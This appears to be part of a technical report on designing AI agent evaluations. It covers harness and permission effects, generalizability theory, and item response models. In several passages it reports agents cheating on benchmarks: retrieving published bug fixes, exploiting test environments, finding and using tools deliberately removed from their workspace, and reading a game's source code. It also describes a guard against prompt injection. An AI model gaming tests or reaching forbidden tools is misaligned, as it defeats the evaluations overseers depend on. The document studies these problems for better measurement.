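The results come from 192 runs of three agents. The 8.7-point difference in criteria passed has a 95% interval from 1.0 to 15.6, which is wide because there were only eight tasks. Agents that found the evidence did about equally well in both conditions, so the extra files seem to have lowered the score by making the evidence harder to find. Hua and Lian calculate that agents with full access would have passed 78.4% of criteria if they had found the evidence as often as agents without the extra files.

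The experts knew the task when they chose the files, so they had already done part of the agent's job. Permissions based on an employee's role are not chosen for the task, and could just as easily remove a file the agent needs. Even the experts sometimes seem to have removed too much. On a task called validation defense, the pass rate was 13.0 points lower with their files, although agents read the listed evidence equally often. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts had left out related records that help agents interpret that evidence. On the audit of a supplier change, by contrast, the experts' files raised the pass rate by 27.1 points.

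The agents also gained by different amounts. Grok 4.6 rose from 65.3% to 78.1% and Claude Opus 5 from 79.5% to 85.8%, which cut the gap between them from 14.2 points to 7.7. Much of Opus's lead probably came from finding files, which the narrower condition hardly tests. Swapping one expert's files for the other's changed a task's pass rate by 6.6 points on average.

### What enforcement can cost

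A guard that enforces permissions can also stop work that the rules allow. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a guard that inspects every tool call just before it runs and can block or alter it. They designed it against attacks that hide instructions in a web page, file or tool description. On the full versions of their benchmarks, the guard lowered task success by at most about three points.

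The guard reduced task success much more on one part of a smaller set of cases used to compare its components. With Qwen-3.8-27B, success on AgentDyn tasks in this set fell from 66.7% to 33.3%, while successful attacks fell from 25% to zero. On the full AgentDyn benchmark, the same model's task success fell by less than three points, from 63.4% to 60.5%. The smaller set has a different mix of tasks, which probably explains the contrast, but the large loss comes from only one model and one subset. In the same comparison, success fell from 76.8% to 67.2% on another benchmark, AgentDojo, and did not change on a third, WASP.

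The model was the same with and without the guard, so the drop on AgentDyn comes from a change in access, and 33.3% does not measure the model's ability. But if a company will run the agent behind such a guard, a test without it overstates how much work the agent will get done.

Tighter limits can also leave task success intact. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks that had both an honest solution and an unintended shortcut. Closing off the shortcuts while leaving the honest solutions available cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of nearly 90%, without lowering task success. Evaluators should therefore test a new restriction on tasks that the rules allow, to see whether it also blocks legitimate solutions.

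### Access to existing solutions

Broad access can inflate an agent's score when the answer to a task is already public. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that running code and using the internet give agents many unintended ways to solve evaluation tasks. Benchmarks built from old software bugs are especially vulnerable to this because the fixes have already been published.

The coding-tool company Cursor measured the effect by rerunning two such benchmarks without the repositories' history or open internet access. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports these results:

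| Benchmark and model | Usual access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.6 also lost less than a point on SWE-bench Pro. On the multilingual benchmark, Composer 2.5 scored higher than Opus 4.6 with the usual access but lower with restricted access.

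An AI auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro, which corresponds to about 55 of its 87.1 points. Yet the score fell by only 14.1 points under restriction. If the auditor was roughly right and the restrictions held, Opus could have repaired most of those bugs without looking up the fix.

The restriction also cut the agents off from ordinary documentation on the web, so losing access to answers may not explain the whole fall. Cursor sells coding agents and promotes its own benchmark, so independent replication would be useful, although the score of Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, fell the most on SWE-bench Pro.

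Whether a looked-up fix should count depends on what the score is meant to measure. A programmer who finds an existing solution has done the job well, and Jain accepts that broad access can be a proper part of some tests. Looked-up fixes become a problem when the evaluator reports the score as a measure of the ability to repair unfamiliar bugs.

### Scoring runs that break the rules

Evaluators sometimes discover after a test that an agent broke the rules. How they treat those runs can affect the result more than anything else in the analysis. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts a run as cheating if the model does better by exploiting a bug in the test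 environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | |

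Counting runs in which an agent cheated as failures suits a score meant to measure what the agent achieves within the rules. That score may underestimate the agent's ability, because the agent might also have solved the task honestly, as Opus 4.8 apparently could with many of the bugs it was given. Counting these runs as successes may overestimate ability, because it gives an agent that obtained the answer improperly the same credit as one that did the work.

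Leaving the runs out assumes that the remaining runs are representative. Here it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

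The amount of cheating can change with the condition. METR believes the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task affect it, and Jain saw more cheating attempts after telling agents to keep working without stopping. A new prompt could therefore change the time horizon through the scoring rule alone, without changing what the model can do.

A run recorded only as pass or fail cannot be rescored later. Thaman avoids this by recording correctness and rule-breaking separately, so a run can be both correct and in violation. With both marks, an evaluator can calculate all three of METR's versions and show how far they differ. Where they differ a lot, it is better to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks, because the evaluator then no longer has to assume what the agent would have done without it.

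Evaluators can apply any of these rules only to the violations they find. NIST recommends reviewing transcripts for cheating even on old benchmarks, because a new model may find new ways to cheat. If the cheating goes undetected, a task in a task bank could look as if it has become easier.

### Removed tools must be out of reach

To measure what a tool contributes, an evaluator compares runs with and without it. The comparison fails if agents in the runs without the tool can still access it. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes a case from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules the agent has to discover. Wu had built a harness with special tools. To measure how much they helped, he gave six agents a stripped-down version of the harness. The tools were no longer in the agents' workspace, but they were still on the same disk.

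All six agents found and used the tools, between 92 and 9,148 times each. Both groups had in effect used the full harness, and Wu withdrew his published claim that its net advantage was roughly zero. He has not yet completed a valid comparison, so the harness's contribution is unknown. In a separate incident, an agent reached the source code of the game it was playing and scored a perfect 100, compared with 46.91 in a clean rerun.

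Wu concluded that he had relied on instructions and on where he put the files, when he needed a barrier. Instructions sometimes work. When Yang and colleagues told Codex not to use its editing tool, it almost always complied, but it had other good ways to edit files. An agent without a good substitute has more to gain from using a prohibited tool. Moving the files is not enough either, because an agent that can search the whole machine can still find them.

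The evaluator should therefore test the barrier before the runs begin by trying to reach the removed tool from the agent's account. Hua and Lian did something similar for files. They planted four errors in their reconstructed company, including a personal file that the employee should not have been able to see, and confirmed their checks caught all four. They also gave the file system and the company's other tools the same employee identity, so that an agent could not use one to get around a restriction in the other.

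In a test of authorisation, by contrast, the forbidden action has to remain possible, as in Zhao and Lin's simulated companies. Otherwise the agent has no opportunity to show whether it would respect the rule. The evaluator then has to isolate the whole environment so that a violation can't affect real people or systems. An evaluator who wants to know both what a tool contributes and whether agents leave it alone when told to needs two sets of runs, one with the tool out of reach and one with it available but forbidden.

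## Choosing what the score is about and planning the runs

An evaluator has to decide what a score will be about before paying for any runs, because the claim determines which runs are needed. A developer choosing a model to build on wants to know which model does better across many harnesses. A company choosing between two finished products wants to know which product does better, regardless of whether the model or the harness is responsible. A security team wants to know how much work one system completes with the permissions it will have once deployed.

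| Claim | A model does unusually well in one harness | The tasks happen to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Model A is better than model B across harnesses | Error | No effect on the order, if both attempted the same tasks |
| System A is better than system B | Part of the result | No effect on the order, if both attempted the same tasks |
| System A completes this share of its work with these permissions | Part of the result | Error |

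The same variation can therefore be signal for one claim and error for another. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol scores unusually low on ShellBench in Claude Code. If a company will run Sol in Claude Code, that shortfall belongs in the score. If the goal is to rank models, the shortfall is error from the harness, and the evaluator should test several harnesses so that such errors average out.

### Harnesses that do the model's work

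Some harnesses handle so much of the task that their scores can't rank models. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found this in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, where an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The grader checked the format of the submission but not the records, so invented records earned the same score as correct ones.

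The researchers then left those decisions to the model and graded its records against the true ones. Scores for eight previously indistinguishable models ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Changing only the grader would have left every model tied, because the harness would still have made the decisions.

They conclude that a score is evidence about a model only if the model makes the decisions the test claims to measure. Otherwise, the evaluator should hand those decisions back to the model or report the score as the system's. But when the decisions were handed back, the models also had to write out the whole set of records, so a zero may reflect trouble with copying as well as bad decisions.

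### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out for educational tests in 1972, lets an evaluator calculate how reliable scores are for a given claim. It splits the variation in results into parts, such as differences between models and differences between harnesses. The evaluator decides which parts are signal for the claim and which are error. Reliability is the signal divided by the signal plus the error, so it runs from 0 to 1. It equals the squared correlation between the scores in the test and the scores the evaluator would get by averaging over all tasks and harnesses of the same kind. For example, a reliability of 0.80 means a correlation of about 0.89.

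Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to 22 agent benchmarks. For ranking models on one benchmark, their formula is:

Reliability = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_e/(n_i n_a))

Here n_i is the number of tasks and n_a the number of harnesses. Each σ² is a variance on the logit scale.

| Term | What it covers | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
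| σ²_M | Differences between models that persist across tasks and harnesses | Nothing, since this is the signal |
| σ²_IM / n_i | Some models do unusually well on particular tasks ("I" is for item) | More tasks |
| σ²_MA / n_a | Some models do unusually well in particular harnesses ("A" is for agent scaffold) | More harnesses |
| σ²_e / (n_i n_a) | Everything else, including luck in a single attempt | More tasks or more harnesses |

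The formula leaves out the average effect of a harness and the average difficulty of the tasks. Both affect every model equally, so they don't change the models' order, provided that every model attempts the same tasks in the same harnesses.

To rank systems instead, Hardy and colleagues count differences between harnesses (σ²_A) and the fit between model and harness (σ²_MA) as signal. The only remaining error comes from the choice of tasks and from luck:

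Reliability = (σ²_M + σ²_A + σ²_MA) / (σ²_M + σ²_A + σ²_MA + (σ²_IM + σ²_IA + σ²_e)/n_i)

The extra error term, σ²_IA, covers harnesses that do unusually well on particular tasks.

Nine of the 22 benchmarks come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 29,923 runs of 54 models in 13 harnesses. On these nine, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking systems but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking models. Five of them show the pattern:

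| Benchmark | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research results) | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

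The last column shows the result if the evaluator kept adding similar tasks forever. The largest gain, on τ-bench Airline, is only 0.097. More tasks remove the error that comes from tasks, but a model that suits one of the harnesses keeps that advantage on every new task.

The figures for models are rough, because each benchmark used only two or three harnesses. On USACO, only one of the 13 models ran in both harnesses, so the data can hardly separate the effects of models from those of harnesses. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the model rankings from two harnesses would match. Their estimate for Online-Mind2Web was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Low reliability can also mean that the models are close in ability, in which case the same benchmark could rank a more varied group well.

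Across the nine benchmarks, the amount by which a harness made a particular task easier or harder had a standard deviation of about 1.0 logit, compared with 0.8 for the lasting differences between models. Liu and Han found no sign of such task-specific effects among three general coding harnesses, but the leaderboard mostly pairs a general harness with one built for the benchmark, so its harnesses probably differ more. An evaluator should therefore not assume that a task bank's difficulties, estimated in one harness, hold in a very different one.

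### A planning example

An evaluator who has estimates of the variances can compare plans before running them. Suppose a small pilot study gives these invented values: 1.0 for lasting differences between models (σ²_M), 0.8 for how well each model suits particular tasks (σ²_IM), 0.4 for how well each model suits particular harnesses (σ²_MA) and 3.29 for the rest (σ²_e). The 3.29 is π²/3, the variance that a logistic model assigns to the randomness of a single pass-or-fail result.

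For 50 tasks and 2 harnesses, the error is 0.8/50 + 0.4/2 + 3.29/100 = 0.249, so reliability is 1/1.249, or 0.80. Most of that error (0.2 of the 0.249) comes from having only two harnesses.

| Plan (invented variances) | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 2 harnesses | 100 | 0.80 |
| 500 tasks, 2 harnesses | 1,000 | 0.83 |
| 50 tasks, 6 harnesses | 300 | 0.91 |
| 17 tasks, 6 harnesses | 102 | 0.87 |

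Adding four harnesses raises reliability by 0.11, while using ten times as many tasks raises it by only 0.03 and requires more than three times as many runs. Even with about 100 runs per model, spreading them over six harnesses is better than spreading them over two, though connecting each new harness to the benchmark also takes work.

The best plan depends on the variances. If the variance from some models suiting particular harnesses were 0.02 instead of 0.4, the plan with 500 tasks and 2 harnesses would reach 0.99, and the plan with 50 tasks and 6 harnesses would reach 0.97. A pilot with only two harnesses gives a poor estimate of this variance, so the evaluator should try a range of values before choosing a plan.

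An evaluator who wants to rank systems may not need more runs. Suppose the average differences between harnesses have a variance of 0.3 and the task-specific differences have a variance of 0.5. The reliability for ranking systems is then 0.95 with 50 tasks, from the same runs that gave 0.80 for ranking models.

Some models do unusually well on one benchmark, and adding tasks from that benchmark doesn't remove the advantage. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of a general model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. They estimate that using 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

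As a check, they drew 15 random tasks per benchmark and repeated this 500 times. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.93 on average with the full ranking, and the top model was the same in 83% of draws. Because the drawn tasks were part of the full set, the agreement looks somewhat better than it would with new tasks.

### Describing one system under one set of permissions

A test can rank systems reliably and still give unreliable scores. A company might deploy an agent only if it completes 60% of its tasks, and an easy set of tasks can lift the agent above that threshold without changing any ranking. Absolute reliability, which measures how reliable the scores themselves are, therefore counts differences in task difficulty as error. Hardy and colleagues found that it was lower than ranking reliability on all nine benchmarks and near zero on several. They call this analysis illustrative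 but advise against reading the leaderboard's scores as absolute measures.

An evaluator with only one system to test needs an interval around its score, not a ranking. For example, if a hypothetical system attempts 50 tasks once each and passes 60%, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 74%, assuming the tasks are a random sample of the system's work. With 500 tasks and the same pass rate, the interval would run from about 56% to 64%. Testing more harnesses would not narrow the interval, because the claim covers only one harness.

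The evaluator should copy the harness and permissions from the planned deployment, because an average over several set-ups may not describe any of them. Gringras (2026) found this with safety scores in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three harnesses. One harness, map-reduce, splits a question among several calls to the model and combines the answers. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. But on questions that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

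Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The interval is too wide to show whether such a score is useless or very good, and Gringras recommends testing each configuration separately. Part of the map-reduce effect probably occurred because the harness dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions when it split them up, a detail that a short description of the harness would omit.

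### Recording the condition

Details like this are why the evaluator should save a full record of the condition with every run. At a minimum, it should cover:

| Part of the condition | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and reasoning setting |
| Harness | Version, instructions, and rules for shortening history, retrying and stopping |
| Tools | Every tool, with the description and error messages the model sees |
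| Permissions | What the agent may read, change or contact, whether the environment or only a rule enforces each limit, and which actions need human approval |
| Network access | None, a list of allowed sites, or open |
| Limits | Time, steps, memory (guaranteed and maximum) and tokens |
| Environment | Identifier of the container image, and dates of any saved pages or data |
| Grader | Version of the tests, or the judging model and its instructions |

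Many of these fields also appear in a disclosure form that Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose for every benchmark submission. Their example gives a limit of 50 steps and 120 seconds per step, which another team could copy. But it describes permissions only as "allowlist-oriented tool governance", without listing what was allowed. The evaluator should attach the list itself and the result of a test showing that the barrier works.

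The reasoning setting matters because it can change a model's ability. Hardy and colleagues treat GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and GPT-5 with minimal effort as different models. The grader belongs in the record because a new version can change scores even when the agent has not changed, as the two ComtradeBench graders show.

### Crossed designs

In a crossed design, every model runs under every condition on the same tasks. If model A runs only in harness 1 and model B only in harness 2, the results can rank the two systems but can't show whether the model or the harness made the difference. The smallest useful design is two models in two harnesses. Leaving out even one of the four combinations can hide the answer:

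| Invented pass rates | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 73% |
| Model B | 62% | Not run |

Harness 2 raises model A's result by one logit. If it does the same for model B, B will pass about 82% of the tasks and stay ahead of A. If it has no effect on B, B will stay at 62% and fall behind. The only way to find out is to run model B with harness 2.

Such reversals occurred in an experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues with three models and three harnesses. GLM-5.1 ranked second in the minimal harness, third in the intermediate one and first in the most elaborate one. Models adjacent in rank were never more than three points apart, so chance may explain some of the changes. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports ranking reversals between harnesses and therefore recommends crossed tests on matched tasks. Close ranks need caution even when the harness stays the same. *What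 Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) found that public results often did not support naming a winner between two closely ranked agents.

*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) uses a small crossed design that controls well for differences other than model and harness. Two models, each in the same two harnesses, played two strategy board games with nine starting scenarios per game, for a total of 72 matches. In each scenario, all four combinations of model and harness played from the same seat, with the same random set-up and against the same two opponents. Each harness ran first in half of the 36 matched pairs, so a change in the model provider's service during the experiment would be less likely to favour one harness.

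Large leaderboards rarely test every combination of model, harness and benchmark. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, only nine of the 54 models ran on every benchmark, and 11 of the 13 harnesses ran on just one. An evaluator can still compare two models that never shared a harness if a third model ran in both harnesses, because its results show how much the harnesses differ. But this assumes that the harnesses differ by the same amount for every model. Hardy and colleagues could estimate typical variances from such links between harnesses, but they warn that the links do not support precise predictions for the missing combinations.

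### Repeated runs

One run per task is not enough to separate luck from a real fit between a model, a harness and a task. Suppose two agents each pass 50 of 100 tasks in one run. One would pass the same 50 every time, while the other has an even chance on every task. A few repeated runs would tell them apart. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It would be 1 for the consistent agent and 0 for the other. Hardy and colleagues had few repeated runs, so they had to combine luck and the three-way effects of model, harness and task in one error term.

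The number of repeats also limits how small a difference the evaluator can detect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks in which the pass rate from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that, with typical variation between runs, an evaluator needs about 9 runs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 for a 1-point improvement. One run may be enough to detect a 10-point improvement.

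Each of those runs covers all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Luck averages out less over fewer tasks, so with 50 similar tasks, detecting a 2-point difference would take nearly 90 runs per agent. Repeating the same tasks, however many times, also cannot show that the difference would hold on new ones, so an evaluator with spare tasks should usually run those first. Repeats are more useful when the evaluator wants to know whether a condition changed the difficulty of a particular task.

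### Running the same agents under every condition

To find out whether a condition changes task difficulty, the evaluator has to run the same agents under every condition being compared. For example, if the same agents run with and without network access, differences in their ability can't explain a change in the results. When the harness changes, the evaluator keeps the models the same instead.

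One shared agent is not enough, because a condition can affect one model in an unusual way, as the tight memory limit did on `bn-fit-modify`. The shared agents should also differ in ability, because an agent that always passes or always fails a task under both conditions does not show whether the task became harder.

Running every agent under every condition is often too expensive. The evaluator can instead run a small, varied set of agents under all conditions and the rest under only one. Results from the first group show how each condition affects each task, and the other agents can be placed on the same scale if the condition affects them in a similar way.

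## Adding tools and permissions to the item response model

Once the same models have run under several conditions, an evaluator can add the condition to the Rasch model. For model m attempting task j under condition c, the log-odds of success become:

logit P = θ_m + γ_c + κ_mc − b_j + δ_jc

The harness is part of the condition here, so θ_m describes only the language model. One condition is the reference, and the new terms describe how the other conditions differ from it.

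| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_m | Ability of the model in the reference condition |
| b_j | Difficulty of the task in the reference condition |
| γ_c | Shift that condition c causes for every model and task |
| κ_mc | Extra shift for one model under that condition |
| δ_jc | Extra shift for one task under that condition; a negative value makes the task harder |

"Contextual item response model" is a descriptive name for equations of this kind, not a standard term, and their components are old. In the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989, a mark depends on the candidate's ability, the difficulty of the task and the severity of the judge. A severe judge lowers every candidate's log-odds by the same amount, just as a restrictive condition lowers every agent's through γ_c. Generalizability theory also uses the word "facet", for any aspect of the testing process that affects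 scores, such as the occasion or the school (Sijtsma and Junker, *Item Response Theory*, 2006).

De Boeck and Wilson's (2004) explanatory item response models calculate such terms from known features instead of estimating each one separately. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the Duolingo English Test. A regression predicts a question's difficulty from its features, so Duolingo can use new questions before many people have answered them.

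### An example with web search

In an invented example, a model has an ability of 1.0 in a reference condition that includes web search, and it attempts tasks with a difficulty of 0.5. Removing search lowers its log-odds of success by 0.3 on every task, perhaps because it can no longer check details, and by a further 2.5 on tasks that need information from the web.

| Invented numbers | Log-odds of success | Probability |
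|---|---|---|
| With search | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 62% |
| Without search, task does not need it (γ = −0.3) | 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 55% |
| The same, for a model that relies on search more than most (κ = −0.4) | 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 45% |
| Without search, task needs it (γ = −0.3, δ = −2.5) | 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 2.5 = −2.3 | 9% |

The last probability is above zero because the model may remember the answer or guess it.

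Suppose the evaluator leaves out δ and fits only a shared shift. If 10% of the tasks need search, removing search lowers the first model's pass rate from 62% to 50%, which gives an estimated shift of about −0.5. If half of the tasks need it, the pass rate falls to 32% and the estimate is about −1.25. Neither estimate is right for any task, since the true shift is −0.3 for tasks that don't need search and −2.8 for tasks that do.

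### Building the equation one term at a time

The most cautious approach treats each pair of model and condition as a separate test-taker, giving logit P = θ_mc − b_j. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, did this with 11 open-weight models and 1,040 planning questions. Each model answered directly, reasoned step by step, or worked in a harness that let it keep notes in files. This approach makes no assumption about how a model and a condition combine, but it can't predict how an untested pair will perform.

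Splitting the ability into θ_m + γ_c makes such predictions possible. With 10 models and 4 conditions, the evaluator estimates 10 abilities and 3 shifts instead of 40 separate abilities. The split assumes that a condition helps or hurts every model equally on the logit scale. The conditions also need to share some models.

Adding κ_mc relaxes that assumption. For the same 10 models and 4 conditions, it adds 27 free terms, bringing the total back to 40. If every model has run under every condition, the new equation is equivalent to estimating a separate ability for each pair, and it fits the data equally well. It becomes useful when the evaluator assumes that most κ terms are small and estimates them as draws from a distribution centred on zero. The estimates for pairs with little data then stay close to the shared shift, while those for pairs with a lot of data can move away from it.

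Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pair scores 0.8 logits higher than θ_m + γ_c predicts, and that the standard deviation of κ across pairs is 0.4. If the standard error of the observed difference is s, the best estimate of κ is 0.8 × 0.4² / (0.4² + s²). With 20 tasks that the pair passes about half the time, s is about 0.45 and the estimate is 0.36. With 200 such tasks, s is about 0.14 and the estimate is 0.71.

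For a pair that has never run, the best guess for κ is zero, so the predicted probability is the same as without the term. But the evaluator now knows how far off that prediction might be. If κ has a standard deviation of 0.4 logits, a predicted pass rate of 50% on tasks of average difficulty should be reported with an interval from about 31% to 69%.

Differences in points can make κ look larger than it is. When Hua and Lian gave agents only the files an expert had picked, Grok 4.6 gained 12.8 points and Claude Opus 5 gained 6.3. The gains are closer on the logit scale, at about 0.64 and 0.44, because Opus started nearer the maximum score, where a logit corresponds to fewer points. An evaluator should therefore compare effects in logits before concluding that a condition suits one model better.

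The last term, δ_jc, lets a condition change the order and spacing of the tasks. It may be needed when a condition helps with some kinds of question but not others, because neither a shared shift nor one that differs only by model can describe that. In the study by Huang and colleagues, for example, step-by-step reasoning made models better at judging single actions, such as whether an action is allowed and what it changes, but hardly helped them work out which goals they could reach.

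This term also needs the most data. With 100 tasks and 4 conditions, there are about 300 values to estimate, and each run of a task gives only a pass or a fail. Suppose eight models of similar ability attempt a task once under each of two conditions, and five pass under the first and three under the second. The estimated difference is about 1 logit, and its standard error is about as large. The evaluator needs more models or repeated runs, or has to pull the estimates towards zero, as with κ.

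| Version | What it can predict | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| θ_mc − b_j | How a pair that has already run will do on other tasks in the bank | Every pair attempts some calibrated tasks |
| θ_m + γ_c − b_j | How an untested pair will do | Each model and condition appears in some other pair, and conditions share models |
| The same with κ_mc | How uncertain the prediction for an untested pair is | Several models run under several conditions |
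| The same with κ_mc and δ_jc | Which tasks the condition makes harder or easier, including for new models | Several models attempt the same tasks under both conditions, preferably more than once |

Even the full equation omits effects specific to one combination of model, task and condition. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, the tight memory limit hurt only those models that began `bn-fit-modify` by installing large packages. Estimating such effects would take repeated runs of every combination.

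### Predicting a condition from its features

An evaluator who has recorded each condition properly can calculate γ_c from the record:

γ_c = β₁ × (search on) + β₂ × (shell on) + β₃ × (network open) + …

Each bracket is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not, and shifts are measured from a reference condition in which every listed feature is off. Five features allow 32 conditions. Estimating each condition separately would require 31 shifts, while the feature model requires five coefficients and can predict the shift for conditions that nobody has run.

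The same method makes δ easier to estimate. The evaluator marks the tasks that need information from the web and estimates one coefficient for all of them when search is off, rather than a separate value for each task. In the invented example, that coefficient would be −2.5. A few runs on each of twenty marked tasks could give a usable estimate, even though the runs on any one task would not.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, used features in this way for agents in eight scientific fields. They estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning from separate diagnostic questions, then predicted success on the agent tasks from those abilities, the field, the breadth of the problem and the harness. The harness accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation, but the study compared just two harnesses, so the harness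 coefficient can't be used to predict the effect of a third.

Predictions for unseen combinations can fail because tools substitute for each other. In the test by Liu and Han, removing either the editing tools or the shell from Claude Code made almost no difference. A model that adds these two effects would predict that removing both also makes almost no difference. But an agent with neither would probably have no way to change a file, and would fail nearly everything. The evaluator can add a term for the combination, but needs runs with both tools missing to estimate it.

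The opposite happens when one tool depends on another. A tool that opens web pages may be useless to an agent that has no addresses, and a search tool may add little if the agent can't open the results. The joint effect of the two tools is then larger than the sum of their separate effects.

Features that always change together cause a different difficulty. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three harnesses on 139 questions from the GAIA benchmark of general assistance:

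- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools;
- a harness with separate planner, actor and rater roles;
- a harness that writes a full plan first and then carries it out.

Starace had meant to give all three harnesses the same tools, but ReAct ran with a web browser and no text editor, while the other two had web search and a text editor. No regression can separate the effect of the ReAct loop from the effect of its tools, because the two always appear together. Only the comparison between the two harnesses with a planner isolates the effect of how the harness organises the work.

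A coefficient can also reflect the benchmark more than the tool. Liu and Han discarded early runs that allowed web access after finding that agents with DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. A coefficient for "network open" estimated from such data would mostly measure how often the solution was online, and would greatly overstate the value of network access for repairing a company's private code.

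Predictions based on features can become less accurate on a new benchmark, as Ge and colleagues found. They had a language model rate each coding task on features such as the complexity of the fix, then predicted the task's difficulty from the ratings. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure; guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.840 for new tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It fell to 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, a benchmark of speeding up code, when the method had seen no tasks from the benchmark being predicted. An equation fitted to the actual results reached at least 0.91 in every case. There is no obvious reason to expect features of conditions to transfer better than these task features, and an evaluator usually has far fewer conditions than tasks to learn from.

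### Fixing the zero of each term

The full equation has more terms than any data can determine. Adding 1 to γ_c and subtracting 1 from every δ_jc in that condition leaves all the predicted probabilities as they were. The same exchange works between γ_c and the κ terms. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, and the evaluator solves it by imposing constraints:

- In the reference condition, γ, κ and δ are all zero, so θ and b describe that condition.
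- The average difficulty in the reference condition is zero, as in an ordinary Rasch model.
- In every other condition, κ averages zero across the models, so γ is the shift for an average model.
- In every other condition, either δ averages zero across the tasks or the evaluator names anchor tasks whose δ is zero.

Such constraints are common. For example, the question-answering study *Do great minds think alike?* (2024) centres its difficulties at zero to make the results identifiable and easier to interpret.

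The last constraint matters most for interpreting the results. If removing search lowers the log-odds by 0.3 on four tasks and by 2.8 on a fifth, all three rows below reproduce those changes exactly.

| Invented numbers | Shared shift γ | δ for tasks 1 to 4 | δ for task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ averages zero | −0.8 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| Tasks 1 to 4 are anchors | −0.3 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Task 5 is the anchor | −2.8 | +2.5 | 0 |

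With an average of zero, four tasks look relatively easier, although nothing specific happened to them. With task 5 as the anchor, removing search seems to make every agent much less able and most tasks much easier. The middle row is the sensible reading, but the evaluator can tell this only from information outside the data, such as knowing that tasks 1 to 4 use only local files.

If the evaluator expects most tasks to be unaffected but doesn't know which, setting the median δ to zero is a reasonable compromise. Here it gives a shared shift of −0.3, the same as the sensible choice of anchors. It fails when a condition has task-specific effects on more than half of the tasks, as removing the network might on a benchmark about web research.

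The choice of reference also affects how to interpret published coefficients. Starace's reference is Claude Opus 4.7 in the ReAct harness. After excluding runs hit by a software fault, he reports a shift of +1.29 logits for the harness that plans first. This is the gain for Opus, not for an average model. Most of the extra terms for the other models are negative, so +1.29 overstates the benefit of planning for most of them.

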